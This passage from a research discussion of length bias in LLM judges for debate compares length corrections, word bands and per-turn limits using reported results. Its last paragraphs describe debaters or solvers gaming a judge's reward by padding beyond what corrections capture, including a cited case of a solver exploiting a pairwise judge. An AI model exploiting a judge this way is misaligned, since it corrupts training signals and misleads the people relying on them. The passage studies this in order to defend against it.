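Any correction for length can make a ranking less accurate if longer answers really are better. When Xu and colleagues applied theirs to SummEval, the set of machine-written summaries, the share of the best summaries that the ranking recovered fell from 0.52 to 0.43. On Nectar, which has seven answers to each prompt, the share fell from 0.58 to 0.52. In both sets, longer texts tended to get higher ratings, so the correction removed some of the real differences in quality.

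Part of the apparent loss of quality could come from a bias in the labels. GPT-4, which favors detail, supplied the rankings in Nectar, and the people who scored the summaries may also have liked length for its own sake.

The same correction worked well on Xu and colleagues' constructed answers, where length was unrelated to quality. It increased the share of best answers recovered by 0.20 to 0.32 for five inexpensive judges. In their main simulation, it stopped helping once the correlation between quality and length reached about 0.45, but this threshold ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the set-up. Correcting an unbiased judge lowered recovery from 0.86 to 0.79 in a simulation.

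One proposal is to use a small set of trusted labels to decide case by case whether to correct for length. Researchers compare the original and corrected rankings with the labels, and apply the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with them at least as well as the original. With 40 labelled pairs, this rule applied the correction in 59% of the cases where it would help and in none where it would hurt. In the cases where it would help, recovery rose from 0.61 to 0.76, compared with 0.85 if the correction had always been applied.

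In debates, a correction for length will hurt the judge's accuracy if the correct side tends to write more, and help if the wrong side does. Researchers should therefore compare the two sides' word counts on questions with known answers before using one.

### Choosing a method for each purpose

For ranking debaters, a word band combined with a length-controlled rating is probably the best choice. The band prevents large differences in length, and the rating's regression adjusts for those that remain. Neither needs an answer key. Researchers should report concessions separately, so that the regression doesn't adjust for them as if they were merely short turns, and publish the ratings with and without the correction. If the debaters rank in the same order both ways, length probably doesn't matter for the ranking.

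When a judge must decide what is true, adjusting average scores for length isn't enough, because it doesn't correct individual wrong verdicts. It makes sense to match the two sides' lengths while allowing enough room for the hardest necessary explanation, and to include checkable evidence wherever the task permits. Researchers can also learn a correction from questions with known answers. Xu and colleagues used human labels to do this for GPT-4o-mini on one of the adversarial parts of LLMBar, and raised its agreement with people from 58% to 86%. On ordinary pairs, where length was a legitimate signal, agreement barely changed, from 94% to 93%. But a correction learned on questions people can answer may not carry over to the harder questions for which they want debate.

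When the verdict is a training reward, corrections made after the judge has read the text are the least reliable, because the debater can adapt to them. For example, the tanh term in the length-controlled formula is 0.96 at two standard deviations and can never exceed 1, so the correction hardly grows beyond that point. If the judge keeps rewarding extra words, the debater can earn a higher reward by writing far more than any debater in the original data. A retrained judge has a similar weakness, because the debater can find kinds of padding that weren't in the judge's training data.

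Length matching would also need testing before anyone used it to set rewards. Kenton and colleagues rewarded a solver based on a judge's comparisons between two of its solutions, without a critic or length matching. The solver learned to exploit the judge even faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time.

An enforced limit on each turn is safer for training, because the debater can't gain from words the judge never sees. Developers could start with a short limit and raise it in stages. At each stage they would test the judge on problems with known answers, and they would stop when its accuracy begins to fall.
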